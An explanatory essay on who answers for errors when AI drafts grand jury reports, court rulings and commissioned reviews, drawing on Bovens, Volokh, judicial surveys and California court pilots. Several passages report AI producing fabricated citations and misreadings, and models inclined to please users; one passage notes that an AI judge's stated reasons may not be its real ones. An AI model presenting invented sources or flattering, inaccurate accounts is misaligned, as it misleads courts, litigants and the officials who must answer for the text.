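# Human accountability when AI produces analysis for legal and policy decisions

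## What accountability means for official analysis

Suppose a civil grand jury in California, a panel of citizens that investigates local government for a year and publishes reports, uses an AI system to draft a report. The draft contains a false finding that a county department closed hundreds of complaints without inspecting anything, and the jurors vote for the report without noticing the error. The county now has to answer the finding in writing by a deadline, although nobody on either side can say where it came from.

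The case is hypothetical, but courts, government agencies, consultants and citizen panels now use AI to draft or check documents of this sort. A grand jury report, a court ruling and a review that a government commissions from outside are all authoritative analysis, meaning documents that others must act on or respond to because of who issued them. Officials have long signed text that their staff wrote, but a judge can ask a clerk where a citation came from and can dismiss a clerk who invented it. When software wrote the text, the people who signed the document may have no one to ask, and it becomes less clear who should answer for a mistake.

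### An actor, a forum and possible consequences

In political talk, "accountability" often means little more than good conduct. Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) proposes a narrower definition that lets researchers establish whether a given official or body is accountable at all. Under this definition, accountability is a relationship between an actor, which may be a person or an organisation, and a forum to which the actor must explain and justify its conduct. The forum may be a superior, a court, a parliament, an audit office or sometimes a journalist. It can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

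Scholars disagree about whether the definition of accountability should include consequences. Some think explanation and debate are enough. Bovens requires at least the possibility of a consequence, because an actor who faces none is only volunteering information. The consequence can be informal, such as bad publicity or a ruined career, and a body other than the forum can impose it. For example, an audit office that exposes waste usually has to rely on parliament to act.

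A recent California case involving AI is an example of such a relationship. Johnson (2026) reported in *AI led to mistakes in Nevada County criminal cases* that the state's Courts of Appeal decided in August to appoint a judge to investigate what had led to AI errors in four prosecutions. The prosecutor's office is the actor and the appeal court is the forum. Whether the district attorney should face sanctions is still undecided.

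Bovens's definition does not count transparency, consultation or good character as accountability. Transparency is a precondition, since a forum needs information, but open records do not bring anyone before a forum that will examine them. Disclosing on a report's cover that AI helped to write it therefore does not establish who must answer questions about it. Consultation comes before the decision and involves no judgement on anyone's conduct. In *Two Concepts of Accountability* (2010), Bovens separated accountability as a virtue from accountability as a mechanism, and a conscientious jury could have the virtue without answering to anyone.

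### Causing, answering and paying

What caused the false finding, who must explain it and who pays for the harm are separate questions, and they can have different answers.

The causes are easy to outline. The model generated the sentence, a juror prompted the model, a committee failed to check the result, and a company trained the system and sold it. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* quotes the political scientist Johan Olsen, who includes "assigning causality and responsibility" among the tasks of accountability, alongside assessing the reasons an actor gives and sanctioning misconduct. But the county cannot tell from a list of causes whom to summon. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands, and describes four ways forums get round it. They can hold to account the organisation as a single body, the person at the top, any member at all, or each individual in proportion to what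 he or she did. Bovens thinks the individual approach is the most morally adequate. It also requires the most knowledge of who did what, and with AI it may run into a responsibility gap, where someone suffers harm but no person had the knowledge or control needed for fair blame.

Liability for damages follows separate rules, and California's grand juries are a clear example. Under section 930 of the California Penal Code, a grand jury report's comments about a person or official whom the jury has not indicted are not privileged, so that person can sue for defamation. In *Brooks v. Binderup* (1995), the California Court of Appeal had to decide whether this was constitutional. The head and deputy head of planning and building services in Yuba County had sued individual members of the 1993–94 grand jury over two reports on their department. The jurors argued that they could not show they had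 acted without malice, because secrecy statutes prevented them from disclosing their evidence and deliberations. The trial court agreed, but the appeal court reversed and let the suit continue. It reasoned that the jurors could use the department's own records and staff in their defence, and that the legislature had meant to make grand jurors cautious about criticising people.

So the plaintiffs could sue the jurors over a report even though the jurors could not freely describe how they wrote it. One of the three judges noted in a separate opinion that a court might order disclosure, but nobody had asked for it. Yuba County did not indemnify its jurors. Three years later, the California Attorney General concluded in *AGO 97-1210* (1998) that a county must defend and indemnify grand jurors when someone sues them over statements within the scope of their reporting duties. If the false finding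 named the head of the department, and the head sued and won, the county would probably pay, although it neither wrote nor approved the report. If the finding named nobody, section 930 would seem to give nobody a claim, and in either case the county would still lack an explanation.

### The civil grand jury's report

California law requires all 58 counties to convene a grand jury every year. San Francisco's Civil Grand Jury has the usual 19 members, who serve from July to June and put in roughly 500 hours or more. A report needs 12 votes. The threshold is 14 of 23 members in Los Angeles County and 8 of 11 in some counties with fewer than 20,000 people, according to *Frequently Asked Questions* from CGJA, a volunteer association that trains civil grand jurors across the state.

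The Penal Code does not mention proxy votes, but CGJA (2025) advises against them in its *Journal*, reasoning that jurors who vote on a matter must take part in the discussion, which an absent juror cannot do. Remote meetings are acceptable if everyone can hear and speak. This matters for AI because, on that reasoning, the vote is evidence that twelve people have heard the case for the report and accepted it. A juror who votes for machine-written text that nobody in the room has examined is not much better placed than an absent juror.

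Under CGJA's guidance, jurors may use AI for research if they treat its output as "raw evidence" to verify and put nothing confidential into a prompt. They may also use secure editing tools, but they may not use AI to write the report, because the Penal Code requires the jury to base its report on its own investigation. CGJA says this guidance is not legal advice, but the jurors in the opening example would have gone against it.

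Several people have a chance to catch the error before publication. CGJA strongly recommends an exit interview, in which jurors read their findings to a representative of the department and discuss them. The jury must also give the department the report at least two business days before release. If the department spots a mistake, the jury can withdraw the report, look into the matter and vote again. The presiding judge reviews only whether the report complies with the statute and, as the Court of Appeal recalled in *Brooks*, cannot suppress it for being "ill-advised, insufficiently documented or even libelous". CGJA finds no authority for a jury to revise its report after release.

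The county is mostly responsible for what happens next. Section 933 of the California Penal Code requires the agency's governing body to comment on the findings and recommendations within 90 days, and "every elected county officer or agency head" to do so within 60. The wording leaves some doubt about who must respond. CGJA reads it as exempting appointed department heads such as police chiefs, while El Dorado County's *Reports and Responses* tells every department head to respond. Under section 933.05, the respondent must either agree with each finding or specify the part it disputes and explain why. For each recommendation, according to the Sonoma County Civil Grand Jury, the respondent must give one of four answers: it has carried out the recommendation, will carry it out, needs further analysis, or refuses.

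Counties both dispute grand jury findings and act on them. In September 2026, Riverside County's supervisors approved a response disputing the accuracy of some findings about code enforcement (MyNewsLA, *Board Challenges, Accepts Some of Grand Jury's Findings on Code Enforcement*, 2026). A week earlier, the county had described new scheduling and training at its Public Guardian's office (MyNewsLA, *Changes Made in Public Guardian's Office After Grand Jury Report*, 2026). The accuracy of findings matters because they can change how an office runs.

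The jury owes much less in return. For 45 days after its term ends, the foreperson and any designees must be available to clarify the report's recommendations. CGJA (2026), in its *Journal*, interprets this to mean that the foreperson may hand the duty to another juror, but that neither may reveal the vote or the jury's internal discussions. If a jury submits its report on the last day of its term, the duty to clarify ends after 45 days, but the board's reply explaining why the finding is false may not arrive until day 90. The statute mentions clarifying recommendations, not defending findings. A later jury can reopen the subject, but it would have to verify everything again. Later juries do follow up on officials' responses. Sonoma's 2025–26 jury reviewed the promises local bodies had made since 2018–19, found that the bodies had kept most of them, and recorded that one office had not replied.

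In Bovens's terms, the civil grand jury is a reasonably strong forum and a weak actor. It can make a department explain itself, but the only consequences it faces are a possible defamation suit and a loss of credibility. Credibility matters to a grand jury because it cannot compel anyone to follow its advice, and its report is, in a phrase the court repeated in *Unnamed Minority Members v. Superior Court* (1989), "the only formal means" of getting its recommendations adopted. But any loss of credibility comes after the jurors have finished serving and largely affects their successors.

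### Charges, rulings, rules and commissioned reports

A criminal grand jury decides whether the evidence justifies a criminal charge. Some places, such as San Francisco, convene a separate civil grand jury. In *Grand Jury*, Roger Fairfax describes a criminal panel of usually 12 to 23 lay people. The prosecutor presents evidence to them and acts as their legal adviser, and they then deliberate and vote in private on whether there is probable cause. They do not explain their decision. The US Supreme Court, in a passage Fairfax quotes, said that they decide "without any review, oversight, or second-guessing".

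This is tolerable because an indictment leads to a trial, where the accused has a lawyer, can confront witnesses and can appeal a conviction. The court in *Brooks* contrasted this with a civil report, which is both the accusation and the end of the matter. A defence lawyer would at least have a chance to catch an AI error in a charge, though perhaps only after months of harm to the accused.

Critics call the criminal grand jury a rubber stamp, and Fairfax reports that federal panels refused only 11 indictments in more than 160,000 cases in 2010. A panel in Norfolk, Virginia, did decline to indict New York's attorney general, Letitia James, but California Insider's *NY Attorney General Letitia James Responds to Reports* noted that prosecutors could try again. Jurors may approve so many indictments because they get all their material from one source, but Fairfax gives other possible reasons.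 Probable cause is a low bar, prosecutors may use hearsay, and they can sound out the jurors and drop a weak case before any vote. Similarly, when people approve most of the AI drafts they review, they may not be checking them, or the drafts may be good.

A judge gives written reasons for a ruling, which tell the parties why one of them lost, and the loser can take those reasons to an appeal court that has the power to reverse. Judges are generally immune from damages claims over their rulings, so they answer for them without being liable, much the opposite of the Yuba County jurors. This arrangement depends on the reasons being the judge's own. When AI errors turned up in the rulings of two federal judges, in New Jersey and Mississippi, both attributed the errors to their staff's use of the tools. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Admit to Using AI After Made-Up Rulings Called Out* (2025) said that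 this raised questions about how closely the judges read what goes out under their names. They gave these explanations in response to questions from the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, which is separate from the appeal courts.

Rules and reports from government agencies have the most contributors. A US federal agency that makes a rule ordinarily publishes a draft, takes comments and explains its final choice, and a court can set the rule aside if the explanation is inadequate. The head of the agency answers to the legislature for the work of people many levels below. Bovens calls this hierarchical accountability, the official route in most public organisations, and notes that agencies also face auditors, professional bodies and interest groups, each with its own standards.

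When a report is commissioned, the consultant answers to the client under a contract, and the client answers to the public for relying on the work. A reader who finds an invented source, as readers did in a report that Deloitte wrote for the Australian government, therefore has no direct claim on the author. This chain of accountability depends on sign-off, a named person's formal adoption of a document as their own or their institution's. Sign-off identifies whom a forum can call to account, whether or not that person read every page.

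### How a language model produces a false citation

A language model generates text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. From the text so far it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, selects one (usually among the likelier), appends it, and repeats the calculation on the longer text. The probability of a whole passage is the product of these steps:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) · P(x₂ | x₁) · … · P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

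Training first adjusts the model to make text like its training material more probable, and further training favours answers that people or automated graders rate highly. Both stages favour true statements to the extent that true statements are common and well rated, but neither training objective itself checks whether a court case exists.

Language models can produce convincing false legal citations because the form of a citation is so regular. A surname follows "People v.", then a volume number, an abbreviation for a series of law reports, a page and a year. If a case appeared thousands of times in the training text, the most probable tokens are the right ones. If it appeared once or never, some surname and some number will still be the most probable, and the result will look just like a real citation. The surrounding prose is equally smooth in both cases. Readers can often take a precise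 reference in human work as a sign that someone consulted the source, but they can't assume this of generated text.

Many current systems search the web or a legal database before they answer, which makes wholly invented sources rarer, but the text can still misreport a real source. The New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage* (2026) still warned lawyers in June that popular models are prone to producing false legal information. A fabricated citation here therefore means a language model's reference to, or quotation from, a source that does not exist or does not say what the text claims. According to defence lawyers' account in the ABA Journal, the Nevada County briefs contained incorrect citations, quotations missing from the works cited, opinions credited to the wrong courts, and misreadings of precedent and the state constitution. A database search can show in about a minute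 that a case does not exist, but someone has to read the case to find a misreading.

### Deciding, drafting, advising and checking

How much any of this threatens accountability depends on what the system does. A system decides when its output settles the matter, as it would if software determined probable cause and no one voted. It drafts when it writes text that people then adopt. It advises when it supplies research or options to someone who writes the document alone, and it checks when it reviews a person's text for errors, such as quotations that do not match their source. CGJA's guidance to jurors draws roughly the same distinctions, permitting research and editing but not drafting.

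When AI advises or checks, the reasons in the document are still a person's own, and that person can explain them to a forum. When AI drafts the document, the person who signs it may have to reconstruct the reasons for it afterwards. When AI decides, there may be no person who had reasons for the decision.

The labels describe what people do with the output, which is not always what the procedure requires. A juror who approves a draft unread has let the system decide. A summary of three thousand pages of evidence counts as advice, but it may determine the finding if no one opens the pages. A checking tool can also do harm if it misses an error and people trust the output more because it passed. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, underlies all of these problems. Experimenters have measured it in people whose task was to review AI output.

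## The view that AI could take over a human body's work

If reviewers tend to approve AI output without checking it closely, one response is to drop the review and test the system itself. Some legal writers think AI could decide cases, or serve as a jury, once it does the work at least as well as the people it would replace. They compare AI with the judges and jurors that courts actually have, who are often slow, who disagree with one another and who sometimes misunderstand the law, so they do not require it to be faultless.

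In *Predictability, AI, and Judicial Futurism*, Kieffaber (2026) treats the replacement of judges as certain. He imagines a country, founded in 2030, where human legislators write the laws and a state-sponsored language model called Judge.AI applies them. People could also ask the model for an opinion before they act, to learn their legal position. Many enthusiasts want AI to have a smaller role. *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026), a critique of them, describes writers who think models are already "good enough" for judges to consider using as help with interpretation, which would leave the decisions to the judges.

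### The complaint against human panels

Dan Potash, who worked for and with government agencies for 35 years, mostly as an attorney, recently sat on a civil grand jury in a small California county. In August 2026 he wrote in The Mendocino Voice that the experience left him doubting whether civil grand juries do more good than harm. The jurors had two days of training. Nearly half of them left before the term ended, including some with investigative experience, and the panel was almost entirely white in a county where 40% of people are not. Witnesses did not see the questions in advance, could not check their answers with colleagues and did not testify under oath. Potash says that when their accounts conflicted, the jury picked whichever version suited the conclusion it was already forming.

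This is one juror's view of one panel, although another member commented under the article that they agreed and had resigned in frustration. Potash would give the work to district attorneys' investigators, Local Agency Formation Commissions (county bodies that already study special districts) and investigative journalists. He does not propose AI, which would fix only some of the problems he describes. Using it would avoid midyear resignations, but the testimony would still come from the same unprepared and unsworn witnesses.

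Trial juries attract similar complaints, and some writers do propose AI as an alternative to them. Hodgson, in *The (electric) lamp*, suggests that criminal defendants in England and Wales should be able to choose trial by algorithm. He cites a 2010 study by Cheryl Thomas in which only 31% of jurors fully understood the judge's directions in the legal terms the judge used. He also mentions a television programme that restaged a murder trial before two juries, which returned different verdicts, one of murder and one of manslaughter. English juries give no reasons, so a convicted defendant can rarely show that the jury reasoned badly. An AI jury could set out each step towards its verdict, and the defendant could challenge a faulty step on appeal.

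Hodgson's argument from delay is weaker. Buckland (2025), in *Future for AI, Machine Learning and Assistive Technology in the Justice System*, puts the Crown Court backlog at over 70,000 cases and expects people to become more willing to consent to automated decisions. But he attributes the delays to shortages of courts, barristers and judges, and to the time people spend going through digital evidence, all of which would also delay trials with an AI jury.

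In *The Silicon Reasonable Person*, Arbel (2025) asks whether a model could predict what ordinary people consider reasonable. Courts now rely on judges' intuitions to determine this, or on juries, which he says suffer from selection and adversarial biases. A good prediction could inform a judge or jury without replacing either.

### Volokh's blind test

The most developed case for replacement predates ChatGPT. Volokh (2019) argues in *Chief Justice Robots* that courts should assess an AI judge by the quality of its opinions, whatever process produces them. He thinks that if the opinions are sound, it does not matter whether the program understands the law or follows rules in any deeper sense.

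Volokh proposes a contest in which the program and, say, ten human judges write opinions in the same cases. A panel of experts, perhaps retired judges, reads the opinions without knowing who wrote which. The program passes if its opinions persuade the panel at least as often as the average human's do. Volokh calls this the Modified John Henry Test, after the railway worker in the folk song who raced a steam drill. John Henry won, but the railway could not hire a whole team of men like him, so the drill only had to beat the average worker.

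Volokh also explains how a program that can write persuasively could choose a result. It would write the best opinion it could for every possible outcome and then issue the one most likely to persuade. If R is the set of possible results, M(r) is the most persuasive opinion for result r, and P(o) is how persuasive a given panel finds opinion o, the program picks:

r* = argmax P(M(r)), over all r in R

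The program would begin as a staff attorney, writing drafts for a judge to review. If judges almost never had to revise the drafts, and the program also passed the blind test, Volokh would promote it to judge, much as a law firm makes an associate a partner and stops checking every brief. However, judges might also rarely revise the drafts because automation bias had led them to stop reading carefully. The blind test is less vulnerable to this bias because the panel does not know which opinions came from a machine.

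Volokh accepts that AI judges would require constitutional amendments, and he suggests trying them first in private arbitration, where both sides can consent. Replacement has begun to take this route. According to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, the American Arbitration Association has developed an AI-driven arbitration platform. Retired judge Herbert Dixon predicts in the ABA Journal's *Judged by an Algorithm* that courts will follow slowly, probably starting with short proceedings that depend on documents rather than on whom to believe.

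### Persuasive or right?

Volokh uses persuasion as his standard because lawyers often disagree about the correct answer, and some doubt that there is one. If a panel of experienced judges finds an opinion persuasive, the panelists think its result is correct. He asks how they could repeatedly be persuaded that an AI judge is right and still call it a bad judge.

The panel could be misled by an opinion that leaves something out. Whoever writes an opinion chooses its facts and precedents, and a reader who does not know about an awkward case will not miss it. Volokh's program searches for whatever raises P, which includes sound reasoning but also omissions that the panel fails to notice. As the program gets better at writing, its opinion for the wrong result also becomes more persuasive, which narrows the difference in persuasiveness that should identify the right one. Volokh relies on retired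 judges' long practice at resisting manipulation, but that probably protects them better from emotional appeals than from gaps in the record. The panel would therefore need at least the full case file and the losing side's brief.

Volokh concedes that when a ruling depends on predicting the effects of a new legal rule, success in the contest may only reflect the panel's errors. For disputes about facts, he proposes a separate test of accuracy. The program and human judges would watch recorded testimony, and the organisers would already know who is lying, perhaps from evidence they have held back. He would test AI jurors the same way, because jurors do not normally give reasons.

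Volokh's concession about facts matters a great deal for a civil grand jury, whose report consists largely of factual findings. A false finding like the one about the uninspected complaints could be very persuasive. He also says that investigating, which means deciding whom to interview and what to ask, would need a different kind of program from the one he describes.

The AI jurors that Volokh and Hodgson describe would hear evidence at a trial and return a verdict, and neither writer proposes an AI grand jury. In a reader comment replying to Potash, a former juror said technology could help "enormously" with government transparency but did not offer a plan.

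Matching the decisions of past criminal grand juries would prove very little about whether a program could do their work, though that work may look easier to automate because it requires only a yes or no and there are plenty of past cases to test a program on. Federal grand juries refuse so few indictments that, in 2010, a program that approved every one without reading anything would have agreed with them more than 99.99% of the time.

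Testing at scale is still an advantage of the AI proposals. If the government published the program, Volokh notes, an advocacy group could run it on a wide range of cases to see whether a litigant's race or wealth changed the result. Nobody can do this with a human judge. But litigants could use the same access to try thousands of versions of their argument until some odd wording triggered a favourable error. A single program might also decide most of the cases in a state, so someone could gain far more by hacking it than by bribing one judge. Volokh suggests having several separately built programs vote, which should help unless they share a weakness.

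### Models against federal judges

Eric Posner, a law professor at the University of Chicago, and Shivam Saran compared AI models with real judges. They measured accuracy rather than persuasion, because the experiments they repeated were designed to have a known result under the law.

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o an appeal that Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn had earlier given to 31 US federal judges. The appeal closely followed the case of Momčilo Perišić, a Yugoslav army chief whom an international tribunal had convicted of aiding war crimes. The legal question was whether his aid had to be "specifically directed" towards the crimes. Half the judges received a precedent that favoured upholding the conviction, and half received one that favoured reversing it. The experimenters also varied the defendant, who was either a regretful Croat who had worked for reconciliation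 after the war or an unrepentant Serb who had ridiculed the tribunal.

The defendant's character was legally irrelevant, but the judges were more likely to rule for a sympathetic defendant and gave precedent little weight. GPT-4o followed the precedent and disregarded sympathy, much as law students had in another run of the experiment. Posner and Saran call this style formalism, meaning that the decision-maker applies only the legal rule. Prompting the model to behave more like the judges did not work.

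The second experiment in *Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026) used a more ordinary case, a car accident. It repeated a study in which Klerman and Spamann had asked 61 federal judges which state's law should govern the accident. A passenger had suffered $750,000 of non-economic harm. Kansas capped such damages at $250,000, and Nebraska had no cap. Some judges had to apply Wyoming's rule, which selects the state where the accident happened. Others had to apply South Dakota's looser standard, which selects the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. The experimenters took this to be the state where both parties lived. They also varied the place of the accident and which party seemed more sympathetic, making eight versions.

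The judges reached the legally correct result 52% of the time, while choosing randomly between the two states would have given about 50%. GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached the correct result every time. Neither the judges nor GPT-5 favoured the sympathetic party.

Part of this gap may come from how the experimenters defined an error. Posner and Saran point out that a standard like South Dakota's gives judges discretion, and some may have used that discretion deliberately. The judges also had only 50 minutes and no real litigants. More importantly for official documents, both experiments supplied the facts and the legal sources, so the models did not have to look for precedents, which they might have invented, or decide which witnesses to believe.

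Later work has confirmed the models' rigidity. *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) compared three models with laypeople, lawyers and judges in six experiments with about 50,000 decisions. The models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law and disregarded the law when told to decide on the basis of justice, while people balanced the two. The models' decisions also varied much less than people's, which makes outcomes more predictable but also means that a wrong decision will be repeated across similar cases.

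In *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026), a sentencing study, every model's sentences were closer to the judges' average than individual judges' sentences were. The study treats that average as a cautious stand-in for the correct sentence. However, any system that tends towards the middle will do well on this measure, and if the judges were all too harsh, a model that matched their average would be too harsh as well.

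Posner does not conclude that courts should replace judges with AI. In an April 2026 lecture reported by the University of Chicago Law School, he said that law students also apply rules rigidly and asked whether anyone would want them as judges. A textualist like Kieffaber might well prefer such students to the 61 judges in the accident case. The experiments show that models can apply a stated rule to settled facts more reliably than judges do, at least under test conditions, but they cannot show how much of a judge's job consists of doing this.

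### Three chatbots on a jury

On 24 October 2025, the law school at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill held a mock trial with ChatGPT, Claude and Grok as the jury. According to UNC School of Law's *AI Jury Finds Teen Not Guilty in Mock Trial* (2025), Joseph Kennedy, a law professor there, designed the case and presided as judge. He based it on a real juvenile prosecution in which he had represented the defendant.

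In the fictional version, Henry Justus, a Black 17-year-old, faced a robbery charge. A white student testified that someone else had demanded his money while Justus stood behind him with a menacing stare. Justus testified that he never moved towards the boy and knew nothing about a robbery. The jurors had to decide whether he had helped or had merely been there. Law students played the lawyers and witnesses without a script, and the organisers gave the models a real-time transcript.

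ChatGPT's first answer leaned towards conviction, Claude's favoured acquittal and Grok's was "torn". The models then read and answered one another's arguments over several rounds, and all three concluded that Justus was not guilty because the evidence did not prove he shared the intent to rob. Nordstrom reports in *The future of automated justice* that this took 13 minutes. In the real case, a judge had quickly convicted the defendant, and the state's Court of Appeals had affirmed the conviction.

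One trial can't show whether AI corrected a biased court or missed something that people could see. Nobody has independent proof of what happened in the real case, and the models were given a dramatised version designed by the defendant's former lawyer, as text without faces or voices. No human jury heard the same performance, so the AI and court verdicts were based on different evidence. Supporters claim repeatability as an advantage of AI, but this trial was run only once. The organisers could repeat it hundreds of times and change the defendant's race to see whether the verdict changed.

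The trial shows that 2025 models could follow testimony, apply a judge's instructions and change their answers during deliberation. But Eli Lynn, a law student, noted in UNC School of Law's *From Brainstorming to Juror?* (2025) that the models kept returning to the question of presence versus participation and seemed to ignore whether Justus knew the others involved. Matthew Kotzen, a philosopher on the panel that discussed the trial, noticed that models described as undecided in their own answers gave confidence scores of about 0.55. If that number meant a 55% chance of guilt, he said, the verdict should have been not guilty.

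Kennedy opposes AI jurors because he thinks people want other people to judge them when their liberty is at stake. But he also gave one of the better arguments for AI jurors, which is that most defendants plead guilty and never see a jury, so their alternative to an AI trial may be no trial at all. In the state figures that Volokh cites, fewer than 3% of criminal filings led to a jury trial.

### Who answers for an accurate machine

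Nordstrom asks who would be accountable for an inaccurate AI verdict. Even a system that made fewer mistakes than any human court would sometimes convict an innocent person, and that person could not hold it accountable. It could give reasons if asked, but Volokh accepts that these might not be the reasons for its decision, since his program picks the result it can best defend. It would also have no career or reputation to lose, which Volokh counts as an advantage because nobody could threaten it or tempt it with a promotion.

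Volokh points out that human judges, too, do not always know why they decided as they did. But others can press them, compare their answers with their earlier statements, and punish them for lying. Posner told his audience that in a close case, "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it."

Supporters of replacement can reply that a legislature could question and punish whoever operates the system. It could ask why a court service chose this program, how often the program had erred and how the service responded, and it could cancel the contract or dismiss the official in charge. Volokh would rerun his contest every three years, giving the evaluators regular chances to remove a bad program. An appeal court could still reverse a poorly reasoned AI opinion. The reply is even stronger for juries, because trial jurors give no reasons and criminal grand jurors decide without review.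 An AI jury with an answerable operator might therefore be more accountable than the people it replaced.

The operator could explain the program's overall record much more easily than a particular decision. Suppose the operator showed that the program convicted 2% of innocent defendants and that human juries convicted 4%. That would be a good reason for a legislature to keep the program, but a wrongly convicted defendant would still not know why the program had found him guilty. The operator could at least rerun his case with one piece of evidence removed and see whether the verdict changed, which no court can do with a jury.

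It is harder to say who should operate an AI civil grand jury. If the county ran it, the county would control its own investigator. Potash already worries that the county counsel advises the grand jury while also representing the county under investigation. The local court could run it, but would then have to defend findings about a department's complaint files even though none of its staff had investigated them.

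## The view that AI may draft if a named person signs

A more cautious position than replacing judges or jurors with AI is that AI may draft an official document if a named person adopts it and answers for it. Keeping a human in the job avoids the problem of who would operate an artificial judge or juror. Supporters point out that clerks already draft opinions for judges and staff lawyers draft regulations for agency heads, and that nobody thinks the opinion belongs to the clerk. On this view, the person who adopts a document is just as responsible for it when AI drafts it.

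The Los Angeles County Superior Court is testing an AI drafting tool. Its chief spokesman, Rob Oftring Jr., defended the tool in KFI AM 640's *L.A. County Courts Test AI Tool to Help Judges Write Rulings* (2026) by saying that research attorneys and law clerks have long summarised, researched and drafted for judges. Such help, he said, "does not supplant the judicial officer's independent role in decision-making". A federal judge surveyed for *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026) lets staff and lawyers use AI, books, Google or a phone call to a cousin, as long as they answer for what they submit. The judge's reason was "I care about the result being correct".

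Supporters of this view have a good reply to the objection that no one can hold software accountable. They can point out that the public cannot really hold a clerk accountable either. A losing party appeals against the judge's ruling, whoever drafted it, and a legislature summons the head of an agency rather than the junior lawyer who drafted the document. In Bovens's terms, the signer is the actor in both cases.

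Judges' workloads are also an argument for this view. Los Angeles has nearly 600 judicial officers for about 1.2 million new cases a year, or roughly 2,000 each. In *Judges On AI*, Alan Albright, a federal judge in Texas, suggests that AI could organise the material for hearings and opinions, leaving judges more time for contested issues.

### How far a model resembles a clerk

A judge who doubts a sentence in a clerk's draft can ask the clerk what it is based on. The clerk will usually remember reading the case or have to admit not having read it. Clerks can also forget or bluff, though a clerk who bluffs is taking a risk. A model will give a fluent answer to the same question, but it generates that answer the same way it generated the draft, and the answer may not describe how the sentence was produced. In a new session, the model may have no record of the draft.

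Clerks can also object. Judges sometimes say that an opinion "won't write", meaning that whoever tried to draft it could not find an honest argument for the intended result. A language model seldom has this difficulty. Volokh's imagined AI judge depends on the ability to write a persuasive opinion for every possible outcome, and a judge who asks for a draft denying a motion will probably get one. Models can point out weak arguments, but they also tend to agree with the user, and one judge in the survey mentioned their inclination to "please" whoever is asking. A judge could partly compensate by requesting one draft for each side, which a model can produce quickly but which would be a poor use of a clerk's time.

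Clerks can also lose their jobs over errors, and another judge in the survey tells clerks that citing a nonexistent case is a firing offence. A model cannot be fired. Its vendor can lose a contract, but that probably depends on how the product performs across many cases rather than on one bad paragraph. The threat of dismissal still deters carelessness when a clerk operates the model, because the judge can question and dismiss the clerk. This deterrent is weakest when the judge prompts the tool directly and nobody else has handled the draft.

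Software may be better than a clerk at showing where a claim came from. Learned Hand, a company that sells an AI system to courts, says its tool links all its output to the source material in the case file. According to KFI AM 640, a feature called Deep Verify also checks every sentence of a generated order against the sources it cites. Few clerks could supply a link for every sentence. But the links cover only what is in the draft. A judge also relies on a good clerk to have read the file and to mention any awkward exhibit that the draft leaves out.

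Nathan Hochman, the Los Angeles County district attorney, worries that an AI draft will sway judges before they have analysed the case themselves. He said that a human clerk's draft has the same effect, so his objection seems to apply to all drafting for judges. AI differs in scale, because one tool could bias every judge who uses it in the same direction, whereas hundreds of clerks will have different leanings and make different mistakes.

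The comparison with clerks therefore works well for the public, since a forum still knows whom to call to account, but less well inside the judge's chambers. A judge can question a clerk to find out how an error happened and then explain it to others. A judge who drafts with a model has to find this out some other way, mainly by reading the sources, which is a large part of the work the tool was supposed to save. Jaitley and colleagues quote a judge who already worries about missing some nuance when editing employees' work and thinks AI multiplies the risk.

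### What federal judges say they do

The same survey is the best evidence of how far the practice has spread in US federal courts. Daniel Linna, one of the researchers, said in Northwestern Engineering's *Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools* that, to the team's knowledge, it is the first study of federal judges' AI use to use a random sample. The researchers randomly selected 502 of the 1,738 active bankruptcy, magistrate, district and appeals judges, about 29% of each type. They emailed the survey in December 2025 and received 112 replies.

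About 62% of those who replied had used at least one of twelve listed AI tools in their judicial work, and 22.4% used one weekly or daily. Judges preferred products built for lawyers, such as the AI features of the Westlaw database, to general chatbots.

Of the 110 judges in the survey, 30% used AI for legal research and 15.5% for reviewing documents. Only two (1.8%) said they used it to draft documents filed in cases, and two said they used it to make decisions. The survey therefore gives little support to the idea that federal judges routinely sign AI drafts.

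Judges may not know how their staff use AI. They reported that 39.8% of chambers had someone other than the judge using AI for legal research, but several said they did not know whether their staff used it. One judge described a clerk who wrote a memo and then, out of curiosity, had an AI tool write one too. Ten of the eleven cases in the AI memo were fake. The judge did not know which tool the clerk had used.

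Chambers' rules vary widely. A third of judges permitted their staff to use AI, including 7.4% who encouraged it. Another 20.4% formally prohibited it, 17.6% discouraged it without formally banning it, and 24.1% had no official policy. Judges applied these labels loosely. One who "permitted and encouraged" AI did not let it generate the content of orders or opinions, while one who "formally prohibited" it let clerks use it for research on Westlaw. Judges repeatedly mentioned the requirement that a person independently verify whatever the AI produces.

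The response rate of 22.3% limits all of these figures. Jaitley and colleagues give a margin of error of about 9 percentage points, but that margin assumes the judges who replied resemble those who did not. If they differ, the true share could be much further away. Sixty-nine respondents had used AI. If none of the 390 judges who ignored the survey had done so, the share among all 502 would be:

69 / 502 ≈ 14%

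If all 390 had used it, the share would be:

(69 + 390) / 502 ≈ 91%

Neither extreme is likely, but enthusiasts may have been keener to reply, or users of AI tools may have been reluctant to admit it. Only six appeals judges answered, too few to represent their colleagues. Fifteen judges gave contradictory answers, reporting some use of AI tools in one and none in another. The replies are a year old and predate the pilot schemes in California.

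### Learned Hand in Los Angeles and Riverside

Two of California's largest courts began testing a tool from the company Learned Hand in early 2026. Its founder, Shlomo Klapper, a former federal appeals court clerk, wants to give every judge and staff attorney an "AI clerk". According to LAist's *California judges are testing a new AI clerk*, the tool combines models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. A judge or attorney uploads the case materials, and the tool organises the record, researches the law and writes drafts.

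In Riverside County, seven civil and probate attorneys have access to the tool under a $10,000 agreement. They mainly use it to draft research memos for judges, and the court's chief executive said they do not use it to draft tentative rulings. The model's work therefore reaches the judge through an attorney, and the comparison with clerks fits this arrangement best.

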